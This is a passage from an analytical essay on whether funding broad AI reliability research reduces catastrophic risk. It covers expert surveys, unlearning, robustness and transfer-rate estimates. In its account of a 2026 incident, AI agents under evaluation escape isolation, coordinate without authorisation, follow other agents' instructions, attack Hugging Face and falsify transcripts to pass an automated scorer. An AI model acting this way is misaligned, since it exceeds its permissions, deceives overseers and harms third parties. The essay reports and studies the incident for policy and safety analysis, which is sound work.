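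Narayanan and Kapoor call research funding "an area in which compromise is healthy", although they think compromise usually fails in AI policy. Releasing models openly, for example, may strengthen society's defences if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system impossible to contain. They complain that current safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and they want more money for questions such as how criminals actually use AI and for joint projects between researchers who disagree about the risks. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people are researching them. He and Kapoor want total funding to grow, whereas drift pays for one kind of research out of another's budget.

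Both men also helped write a paper, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), proposing that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. This work is closer to the systems that worry catastrophic-risk donors than most of NSF's first-round projects were.

Their general policy is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working. They sort resilience measures into four groups and call three of them "no regret" policies, which would help whatever AI turns out to be. The three groups include early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and more research on AI risks. The fourth group, which includes open model releases, would help if AI is normal but might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

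Some evidence suggests that people who disagree about what AI is can still agree on policy. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) calls the view of AI as merely a new tool deeply wrong but says its policy conclusions may be correct, because the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Someone who mainly fears losing control of the West's own systems could easily disagree.

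The case for resilience, even if fully accepted, would not justify much of the drift described earlier. Much of the work of resilience consists of securing hospital computers, paying people who report software flaws and screening orders for synthetic biology, none of which requires a grant for machine-learning research. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in May 2026 that the US government had a poor record on resilience, partly because so many legislators and agencies have to act together. A donor persuaded by their case might do better to fund some of these measures than another study of robot control.

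### How the optimists answered the events of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating hacked their way out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, treated the incident as a warning to every company using agents. It also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, which located the risks mainly in deployment, where customers and regulators can slow things down. OpenAI was still testing these agents, so customers' caution offered no protection.

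Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Many people in AI safety saw the incidents as a failure of alignment, while many security specialists saw them as plain negligence. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with both. They think OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they don't expect known methods to be enough for more capable agents, and they say that alignment alone won't prevent such incidents either. They want funding for research on controlling those agents, for turning existing research into usable tools, and for changes inside companies so that people use the tools.

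They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep up, provided the investment and policy are right. Their earlier position was less conditional. In 2025 they argued that people could stay in control without technical breakthroughs, and Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, summarised the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track". Part of the September essay covers how their views on safety have changed.

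The change brings them closer to the critics of drift on what to fund. UK AISI asked applicants to its Alignment Project to work on two problems, one of which is controlling capable agents. An optimist persuaded by the September essay and someone who fears human extinction could now both approve a grant for that research, though they would probably still disagree about a grant for drone navigation.

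### A wider definition of safety

The generalist case does not depend on optimism about how AI turns out. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to treating AI safety as mainly the prevention of existential catastrophe. They think this puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and gives people who doubt predictions of catastrophe a reason to resist safety measures. They reviewed the field's literature, most of it peer-reviewed, to show that its work is broader.

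They searched two databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They narrowed the results with words connected to designing, training, running or retiring a system. They also followed citations from 11 influential papers to find work the database searches had missed. The databases yielded 2,666 papers and the citations another 117. They then dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give a clear need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383 papers, about one in seven.

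Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the type of risk they addressed. The table starts with the most frequent type.

| Type of risk | Examples of what the papers studied |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Models that perform badly when data are mislabelled, unusual or corrupted |
| Lack of monitoring | Systems whose inner workings people cannot follow or check |
| System misspecification | Misunderstood requirements, poor design choices, slow retraining |
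| Lack of control enforcement | Systems whose goals do not match human preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that break safety limits while learning by trial and error |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs or training data that somebody has altered to mislead a model |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that modify themselves, bypass their rewards or resist correction |

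The few papers that deal directly with existential risk belong in the bottom row. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They call for the field to welcome people with different motives, which they expect would attract more funding. They also say they do not want to diminish research on existential risk.

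Their ranking depends partly on how they searched. In statistics, a robust method is one that still works when some of the data are bad, so a search for "robust" will turn up many papers on noise and outliers. The requirement that a paper be motivated by safety should have removed many of these, but an author can meet it without having thought about catastrophe.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ended their search on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. They left out discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much catastrophic-risk research appears, and covered preprints only by following citations. These choices probably make catastrophic-risk research look smaller than it was at the time, and much smaller than it is now. They list all three choices as limitations.

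A complete and up-to-date count of what researchers publish under the name of safety would not settle the funding dispute either, because the dispute is about how much each kind of research reduces catastrophic risk. A hundred papers on mislabelled data may do more or less to prevent a disaster than one paper on deceptive models. A critic of drift could even cite the review as evidence that work on noise and outliers already has plenty of support.

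A wider definition of safety may attract new donors, but it also lets more applicants compete for the money that existing donors set aside for preventing catastrophe. Larks feared roughly this from NSF's involvement. The review refutes the claim that mainstream researchers ignore safety, but a generalist who defends those researchers' work as protection against catastrophe still has to explain how it would provide that protection.

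### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe happens abruptly, for example when a superintelligent system pursues a harmful goal and nobody can stop it. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over time, until it collapses after a further shock that it might once have withstood.

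She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has polluted public debate, criminals break into homes through connected appliances, and constant surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. None of these harms would end civilisation on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, mistrust makes it harder to restore order, governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

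If a catastrophe could happen this way, some research that looks broad would be targeted at catastrophic risk. A funder might support research on keeping power grids stable because a blackout could set off the collapse. One of NSF's first-round projects was about power grids, but the fit is imperfect because the blackout in Kasirzadeh's scenario results from an attack, and NSF had excluded research on defending against attackers. Research on drones that cope with wind is harder to connect to the scenario. The scenario also mostly involves large numbers of ordinary AI systems, so a donor who gave money to make the most capable systems safe may reasonably say that this is a different project.

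Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that modern societies depend on one another far more, citing COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic shows that a local shock can spread quickly, but it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because societies recovered. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the accumulated harm is catastrophic but not existential. This version is easier to believe, and the harm would still be serious enough to concern catastrophic-risk donors.

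She also answers the objection that nobody could track so many small harms. In her view, this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, and simulations could help test and refine the hypothesis. Until these tools exist, the hypothesis gives a funder little help in ranking projects, because almost any study of bias, privacy or reliability might strengthen society slightly. The funder could still demand a threat model, in which applicants name the institution or infrastructure that might fail, explain how the failure would spread, and show how their research would prevent it.

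Narayanan and Kapoor say that the shift in focus they recommend roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction. But they doubt that accumulated harms would be existential, and they worry less about hackers than about what companies do in ordinary business. All three might support the same study of AI surveillance. Kasirzadeh could count it as protection against a collapse, while Narayanan and Kapoor would consider the surveillance itself enough reason to do the study.

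### Room for more researchers

Aidan O'Gara, an AI safety researcher, makes a different argument for breadth, based on the size of the field. He was defending research on adversarial robustness, which aims to stop people from manipulating a model with misleading inputs, though he did not claim it was the best thing for any particular person to work on. He expected money and staff to increase dramatically, and imagined a field of 10,000 people later this decade. He worried that safety researchers concentrated on too few directions to absorb so many newcomers, mainly mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight, which develops ways for people to supervise AI whose work they cannot easily check. A field that large should include some directions that an organisation with a dozen researchers might be right to ignore.

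One argument for broad funding is that targeted work has diminishing returns. The twentieth team to study a question usually adds less than the first, so at some point a new team does more good in a direction that looked second-best when the field was small. This can be true even if targeted work is much more valuable on average.

O'Gara thought adversarial robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of the research by people focused on AI safety, which would be 500 to 1,000 people in the field he imagined. A donor could cite him to justify giving robustness a modest share of a portfolio, but not most of it. He also thought some of the value came from safety-minded researchers drawing others in the subject towards more useful problems, which partly supports the focus argument. His example doesn't help defend the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which excluded adversarial robustness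 research.

Whether the main directions are full may have changed over time. Larks and Habryka thought in 2022 that the field was short of people, not money, so the existing directions presumably had room then. UK AISI later received far more applications for alignment research than it funded. Some of the rejected proposals were surely poor, but targeted research could probably have used more money. The case for spending on other directions is weaker while good targeted proposals go unfunded.

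### Standard problems with catastrophic uses

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, and his co-authors argue that many problems in ordinary machine learning bear directly on existential risk. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which he published with three colleagues in 2021, lists research problems for academics. He and another co-author later explained that the list did not discuss existential risk fully because many academics would not have been open to the subject. They then reassessed many of the same problems for readers who do worry about it, rating each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. They also considered whether general progress in AI would solve each problem anyway, and whether working on it would make AI more capable in other ways, which they wanted to avoid.

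Adversarial robustness is their main example of a problem that academics already knew well. They argue that higher accuracy on normal inputs does not necessarily make a system robust. If so, society cannot count on models becoming robust as they improve. When they wrote, no model matched human robustness even on a simple set of handwritten digits, and Tesla had not solved the problem for its cars despite having petabytes of driving data. But they expect future attacks to take more forms than academics usually study, so grants for the standard version of the problem may not address all of the danger.

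Hendrycks and his co-author also list honesty, which they distinguish from truthfulness. An honest model asserts only what it believes to be true, while a truthful model must also be correct. They care about honesty because a deceptive system could hide its plans until people could no longer stop it. They prefer to work on honesty separately from truthfulness because improving accuracy also makes a model more capable. NSF's award to Zhao and Zhang, to make language models more consistent and less prone to fabrication, appears closer to truthfulness. The work might help catch a lying model, but it would be worthwhile even if no model ever lied.

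The list is far narrower than broad work in general. One of its highest-rated problems for both importance and neglectedness is how to make models avoid gaining more power than they need, and only a handful of people were working on it. Somebody who agrees with Hendrycks has good reason to pay mainstream researchers to work on problems like that with their existing methods, but much less reason to pay for whatever those researchers already planned to do.

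The list does give generalists some evidence that it is uncertain which research would reduce existential risk. Hendrycks and his co-author include robustness to unusual events among the areas that bear on that risk, while Critch thought research on unfamiliar inputs would help very little. All three take the danger seriously and know the technical field, yet they disagree. A donor with less expertise has even less reason to be confident in one answer.

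Generalists conclude from these arguments that a broad portfolio is a hedge, because parts of it may help if the catastrophe comes by a route that targeted researchers did not anticipate. They also claim that tools built for ordinary systems will transfer to more dangerous ones, and that broad grants train people who can later work on catastrophic risk. An optimist can support broad funding without believing any of this, as long as the work prevents enough harm today.

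## Whether reliability research helps against catastrophic risks

The generalist case depends on ordinary reliability research helping with more dangerous systems at least some of the time. The transfer rate is how much it helps, as a share of what the same amount of targeted work would do. The rate is negative if ordinary reliability research makes a catastrophe more likely, for example by giving people false confidence in a dangerous system. It can exceed 100% if the targeted alternative is bad enough.

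A tool built for ordinary systems has to meet three conditions before it helps with dangerous ones:

1. The dangerous failure has the same cause as the ordinary one. Better vision helps a car that misses pedestrians in fog, but it does nothing about a system that reads the situation correctly and pursues the wrong goal.
2. The method scales to large general models. A proof that takes an hour for a network with a few thousand parameters may be out of reach for one with hundreds of billions.
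3. The method still works when the system behaves differently under test. A car's camera can't recognise a safety inspection, but a capable language model sometimes can.

The tool must meet all three conditions, so the chances multiply. Suppose a robustness project has a 50% chance of addressing the right cause, a 40% chance of scaling if it does, and a 50% chance of meeting the last condition if it scales. Its overall chance of helping is 10%. A targeted project with chances of 90%, 50% and 60% has a 27% chance of helping. If a success is worth the same in both cases, the transfer rate is 10/27, or about 37%. If a targeted success is worth three times as much because it deals with the worst failures, the rate drops to about 12%. These inputs are invented, but they show why people who agree about robustness research can still disagree about the rate. Anyone who shares Wentworth's low opinion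 of most targeted work has reason to put the rate higher.

### Unlearning, from privacy to weapons

Machine unlearning began as a privacy tool. A company that deletes someone's records may still have a model that can reproduce them. Training a new model without those records is expensive, so researchers looked for cheaper ways to make the existing model behave as though it had never been trained on them. Safety researchers later applied the idea to hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge of biological weapons. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a 2024 method, RMU, that scrambles a model's internal representation of hazardous text while preserving its representation of other text. RMU was released with WMDP, a benchmark for measuring how much hazardous knowledge a model has.

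The later results are discouraging. Unlearning methods alter parameters that the model also uses for its general abilities. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* cites a 2024 finding by Doshi and Stickland that ordinary further training, even on unrelated data, restores the removed knowledge. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing methods also fail under 4-bit compression, which stores a model's parameters less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware. A model could therefore pass a safety check and then regain the knowledge when somebody compresses it. The paper's method does better on multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards, but the paper doesn't call it a complete solution.

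These failures occur partly because a company that deletes personal records usually wants them to stay deleted, while a person who obtains a model with public weights may want the hazardous knowledge back. Calling both problems "machine unlearning" makes them look more alike than they are, and *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term for language models.

Some researchers now try to keep hazardous knowledge from spreading through a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for filtering it out of the training data, and *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* proposes moving it into components that a developer can remove. Privacy research supplied the original idea, but people worried about weapons had to build the benchmark, find the weaknesses and look for alternatives. They deserve most of the credit for any protection that results.

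### A decade of robustness research

Adversarial robustness has a longer record. In 2014, researchers reported that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input could make a neural network give the wrong answer, and others spent the next decade proposing defences. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that most of these defences contributed "little measurable progress". Later evaluations found flaws in most of them, often using standard attacks that already existed when the defence was published.

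The mathematics helps explain how this could happen so often. Researchers measure a model's weakness at an input x by the largest change in its output that an attacker could cause:

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), over all x̃ in C(x)

Here f is the model, C(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, and d measures how far the output moves. A robust model has a small δ*. Calculating δ* exactly is too hard in most practical cases, so researchers bound it. A successful attack gives a lower bound, and a mathematical certificate gives an upper bound. Researchers who test a defence with a weak attack will find only small changes and may conclude that the model is robust.

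C and d are hard to specify for language models, because an attacker can write almost anything and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Schwinn and colleagues note that automated attacks on these models do worse than skilled people, so tests that rely on them probably overstate robustness. Many researchers use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and these judges are often only slightly better than chance.

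Schwinn and colleagues want research on the subject to continue. They would keep some habits from the older work, such as publishing the model and the defence so that others can attack them, and never relying on secrecy. They also recommend narrower problems on which progress can be measured. Theirs is a position paper by people in the field, and "little measurable progress" is their judgement, but the later evaluations give it solid support. Hendrycks may still be right that robustness matters for existential risk, even though most of the past defences were unimportant. A donor who funded work on the standard image problem in 2016 would mainly have bought lessons about how to test a defence.

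Participants in Alur's workshop had a similar complaint. According to *Science of Safe AI*, many robustness methods assume narrow and artificial threats. Researchers who attack vision systems often make only small changes to an image's pixel values, but real disturbances include rain and fog, so some of this research may not transfer well even to cars.

### Proofs about learned systems

For a neural network, formal verification might produce a proof, called a certificate, that no allowed change to the input alters the answer. Such a proof has an advantage over testing if the system might recognise a test and behave differently, because a valid proof covers every case within its assumptions.

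Verification scales much worse. Schwinn and colleagues say most certification methods either could not handle large datasets or required substantially more computation, and that the gap between what certificates guarantee and what attacks achieve remains wide. They expect language models to make both problems worse. The workshop participants also found that verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody can write them as a formula.

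Verification may help more with the conventional software around a model. Engineers can write down a specification for the program that limits an agent's access to a network, and that program doesn't grow as the model grows. A proof could still depend on a false assumption, such as that no other program the agent can reach has a flaw. But a grant for verifying such software seems more likely to reduce catastrophic risk than one for verifying a small image classifier.

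### Dictionaries and unfamiliar inputs

Sparse dictionary learning comes from signal processing, where engineers use it to describe an image or sound as a combination of a few elements from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Interpretability researchers apply the same mathematics to a language model's internal activity, which at any moment is a long list of numbers, x. They look for a dictionary D and a list of weights a, most of them zero, such that Da is close to x, often by minimising ‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises using many elements at once. Researchers hope each element will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or an attempt to deceive.

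This is a real case of transfer, since the method was useful for pictures and sound long before anyone applied it to language models. It also doesn't require the failures to share a cause, because it is a tool for looking inside a system. The last condition is more worrying, because if a model's internal activity also changes under test, a dictionary built from tests may miss what happens in use.

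Arguing from successful tools like this one is also risky. Nobody lists the signal-processing methods that proved useless for AI safety, so a history of the tools that transferred will overstate the chance that the next one does. A donor worried about AI would have had little reason to pick this method in advance.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs seems closer to what a catastrophic-risk donor wants. A detector compares a new input with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much, so that a person or a simpler system can take over. The workshop participants described a pressing need for safety guarantees that cover threats absent from a system's training. They also noted that software monitoring a system in use seldom has correct answers to check the system's outputs against. In medicine, each new patient may differ from the training data in some way, so a sensitive detector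 could raise so many alarms that doctors ignore them.

General models make the problem harder because people use them for nearly everything, and much of that use is unfamiliar but harmless. A model may also do something dangerous on an input that looks ordinary. Critch's rating of 1 out of 10 for this area seems too harsh if a detector can monitor an agent's behaviour as well as its inputs, but funding the usual research on unfamiliar images would do little to produce such a detector.

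### How 53 experts ranked the research

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), published with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, is the closest thing to a comparison across the whole field. It covered 105 technical areas. Experts rated each area they knew from 1 to 5 on whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and on whether about $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable advances. Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a "promise" score out of 25.

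The ranking covers the 76 areas that at least three people had rated on both statements, including areas close to catastrophic risk and areas that mainstream researchers have studied for years.

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring language-model agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
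| Controlling untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 35 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 |
| Formal verification | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |
| Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 |
| Targeted changes to model behaviour, including unlearning | 67 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
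| Control theory | 72 | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.04 |

The ratio of two promise scores is not a transfer rate, because an area about which everyone felt neutral would still score 9 (3 times 3). Adversarial robustness has nearly half the score of deception research, but robustness, unlearning and control theory all score close to 9. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that solving these problems would significantly reduce severe harm. They rated formal verification as more important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

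Debate, which is plainly targeted, ranked only three places above uncertainty quantification, which many mainstream researchers study. The experts mostly favoured practical tests and monitoring over both theory and methods for making a model safe. Within interpretability, checking whether the methods work ranked 13th, while feature and circuit analysis ranked 60th and produced the second-largest disagreement of any area.

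Only 53 of the 515 researchers whom O'Brien and colleagues invited took part, and only four rated adversarial robustness. The invitations went mainly to people who had written papers that the survey team chose as examples of each area, so many respondents may have been rating their own subject. The team took most of its list of areas from a 2024 review of safety problems in large language models, then revised it after talking to about 15 experts. It acknowledges that its own judgement may have biased the selection. The ranking also leaves out much of the mainstream research that catastrophic-risk funding has supported, because too few people rated any of the areas in fairness or in the safety of systems other than language models, including robotics.

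The survey's threshold for severe harm was also low, at more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. A fault in a large fleet of self-driving cars could cause that much harm. The low threshold should have favored classic reliability research, which makes its low ratings more striking. But the survey closed in March 2025, and some respondents might rate isolation and security differently after the events of July 2026.

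### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

The attack on Hugging Face is the best available case for asking which kind of research would have helped. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the full extent of its models' hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, reconstructs what the agents did. OpenAI meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

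OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report describe several causes. The last column of this table is a judgement about whether each cause depends on capable agents.

| Cause | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Broken test tasks | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible | Ordinary |
| Weak isolation | Supporting software had flaws that agents found and combined | Ordinary flaws, unusual attackers |
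| Missing safeguards | OpenAI did not apply its usual monitors and product protections to these tests | Ordinary |
| Slow response | A team saw warning signs in late May, but the people handling a July security incident did not grasp their significance | Ordinary |
| Rewarded cheating | Training sometimes rewarded agents for getting round a task | Old problem, worse with capable agents |
| Persistence | Agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks as they kept working | Mostly new |
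| Unauthorised cooperation | Agents with separate tasks shared discoveries and divided up work | New |
| Borrowed goals | Agents followed instructions from other agents | New |

Good ordinary practice would probably have stopped this attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. OpenAI made both estimates after it knew what to look for, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Still, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs, which supports the view that the attack was preventable.

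This incident does little to support broad research grants. OpenAI already had the monitors and product safeguards but didn't use them on these tests, and a new paper on robustness would not have changed that. The incident is better evidence for applying known methods, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, than for inventing new ones. The monitoring was also close to targeted work on AI control. O'Brien and colleagues credit Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute with supporting Redwood Research's work in that field.

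Most reliability research is poorly suited to the newer causes. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. They had not misread an image or made a factual mistake, so a more accurate model might have attacked more effectively. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to agents looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. In both accounts, capable agents were trying to get a passing score in a way nobody had intended.

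METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, apparently to make their work look legitimate to the scorer. The percentage is imprecise because METR had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately saw. Still, the incident makes it hard to dismiss the worry that AI systems may behave differently when tested. Anyone who checks an agent's work by reading the agent's own record needs some protection against false records.

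A detector for unfamiliar inputs might have helped a little. OpenAI says the agents' improvised message board put them outside the conditions in which it normally trains models, and a detector might have flagged this. But the company also found that training had, in rare cases, rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, so a detector that treated all of the training data as normal might not have flagged the message board.

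One of OpenAI's planned remedies is to have agents stop or ask for help when a task is broken, much as a diagnostic program can refer an uncertain case to a doctor. Older reliability research on when a system should decline to answer could be useful here. OpenAI is also training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions over long tasks, which will require research on agents themselves. The technical report recommends familiar security principles for isolation, such as giving each program only the access it needs and using several independent controls in case one fails.

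### Estimates of the transfer rate

No experiment has measured the transfer rate, so the ranges below are judgements. They compare broad work with targeted work of average quality and don't account for who else would pay for the research. That omission matters most for security research, which companies have strong reasons to fund.

| Type of work | Judged transfer rate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
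| Safety of one kind of machine, such as a car or drone | 0–5% | The causes and the definitions of safety rarely carry over |
| Fairness of ordinary decision systems | 0–5% | Few routes to a sudden catastrophe |
| General methods for robustness, verification or unfamiliar inputs, developed on small models | 3–25% | Ideas and testing habits carry over better than the methods |
| Reliability of large language models and agents | 15–60% | The work is on the right systems, but often on honest mistakes |
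| Isolation and security of the computers that run AI | 25–100% | Useful whatever the agent's motive |

Someone who accepts Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that smaller harms can accumulate into a catastrophe should use a higher range for fairness. The range for general methods is wide because a few of them, like sparse dictionary learning, may prove very useful, but most of the robustness defences that Schwinn and colleagues discuss did not prove very useful. Work on language models is done on the right systems, but some of the improvement may come anyway as models become more capable.

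Security has the widest range. Respondents to the IAPS survey rated access control 4.75 out of 5 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so they thought $10 million would not go far. The July incident supports the importance rating. But better isolation would not give an agent the right goals, and a sufficiently capable agent may find flaws that nobody has thought to look for.

These ranges imply a low average transfer rate for a programme like NSF's. If its 11 first-round projects count equally, the average is between about 4% and 22%. Five of the projects are on particular machines or power grids, four are on general methods and two are on generative models. The 20% assumed in the 2020 forum post is near the top of that range, and most of the range is consistent with Shlegeris's suspicion that the true figure is lower. The two projects on generative models account for about half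 of the upper figure and more than two thirds of the lower one. Replacing one of the machine projects with a third project on generative models would raise the average to between about 5% and 27%.

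## Whether reliability research would be paid for anyway

A grant can pay for useful research and still change very little, because somebody else would have paid for the same research. Additionality is the share of funded work that would not have happened without the grant. The transfer rates estimated above leave it out. To put it back in, multiply the transfer rate by the additionality of the broad grant and divide by the additionality of the targeted grant that the money could have bought instead:

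relative value of a broad dollar = t × A(broad) / A(targeted)

Suppose a project on the reliability of language models has a transfer rate t of 40%, but companies would have done three quarters of the work anyway, so only 25% of it is additional. If 80% of a typical targeted grant is additional, a dollar spent on the project does 12.5% as much as a targeted dollar (0.4 × 0.25 / 0.8). If both grants were 80% additional, it would do 40% as much. A donor can therefore agree that broad work helps and still decline to fund it because companies would do most of it anyway.

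Sometimes a grant only makes work happen sooner. If a company would have fixed a fault in 2028, a grant might get it fixed in 2026. For catastrophic risk, those two years matter only if dangerous systems arrive during them or if other research builds on the fix.

### What customers will pay for

The commenter on the 2020 forum post who had put AI models into hospital radiology clinics described how customers force companies to pay for reliability. The models performed poorly on scans unlike their training data, so the team had to build more models to catch the outliers and to check that each image showed the right part of the body the right way up. The commenter thought every large company using machine learning had the same trouble, and so had a strong commercial reason to fix it.

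Ben Garfinkel, whom the post's author quoted, extended the argument to AI systems with the wrong goals. A cleaning robot that cares only about removing dust may throw out a dusty heirloom or rip open a cushion to reach the dust inside. Nobody will buy that robot, so its maker has to find a way to teach it what people want. The post's author worried that a company can profit from a fix that is only good enough for a weak robot, and that the fix may help it build a stronger one it can't control.

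*Science of Safe AI*, from the researchers at Alur's workshop, makes the opposite claim, that industry gives safety less priority because its value is hard to turn into money. The two claims apply to different kinds of reliability, so they conflict less than they seem to.

Customers pay to avoid failures that are frequent, visible and easy to blame on the product, such as a chatbot that invents court cases or a scanner that misreads chest images. Regulators add pressure in some industries, because a company that must show evidence of safety has a reason to pay for research that produces it. The workshop participants listed existing or developing safety standards for self-driving cars, medical devices and aircraft. NSF's two projects on road vehicles are in a field with such a standard, so their additionality is probably below average for the programme.

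The claim about monetising safety fits general methods better. A new way of certifying systems in which vision and control depend on each other would help every aircraft maker, including those that had not paid for it, so each company would rather fix its own product and leave the general theory to others. Proofs have a similar problem, since a buyer who has watched a system work for a year may not pay extra for a guarantee.

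The claim also fits disasters too large for the company responsible to pay for. The prospect of a lawsuit encourages a company to prevent an accident that would cost it $50 million, but does less to prevent one that would cost a thousand times what it owns, because it can lose only what it has. Market pressure is therefore weakest for the harms that catastrophic-risk donors care about most.

Recent evidence on companies mostly supports the workshop's claim for the most capable systems. A July report from the Future of Life Institute, covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), found that the largest AI companies had weakened important safety commitments as their models became more powerful. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns on AI risk and chose the grading criteria, so the grades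 matter less than the trend toward weaker commitments. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, concluded from a rough staffing estimate that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Headcounts and publications are poor measures of what companies spend on reliability, though. An engineer who stops a model from corrupting spreadsheets probably doesn't have "safety" in her job title, and her employer has no reason to publish her methods. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts publications, and its author warned LessWrong readers that the count's connection to what they wanted to know was doubtful. These counts probably miss most of the reliability work that customers pay for, which is the work a donor should avoid duplicating.

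Targeted work also gets money from other sources. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Some of the gap may come from how the author sorted the grants, but AI companies and universities evidently paid for a lot of interpretability research. A critic who assumes that targeted grants fund only work that would not have happened otherwise therefore overestimates their effect.

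### Reliability that comes with capability

Some reliability problems may shrink without anyone funding research on them, because models generally improve as developers make them larger and train them longer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far this was true of safety benchmarks. By "safetywashing" they meant presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. The models they tested, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, are now well out of date, so the study is best read as a history of which problems were already shrinking as models improved in 2024.

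They began by giving each model one score for general capability. They took 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. After putting the columns on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its result on that combination:

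capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

PC₁ is the list of weights used to compute each model's score. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which lack the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ran the same models on safety benchmarks, scored the results so that higher always meant safer, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model is always safer, and −100% means it is always less safe. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

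| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Classifying naturally confusing images | 97.9% |
| Answering questions used to study the supervision of advanced AI | 77.7% and 88.8% |
| Recognising what is ethical | 82.2% |
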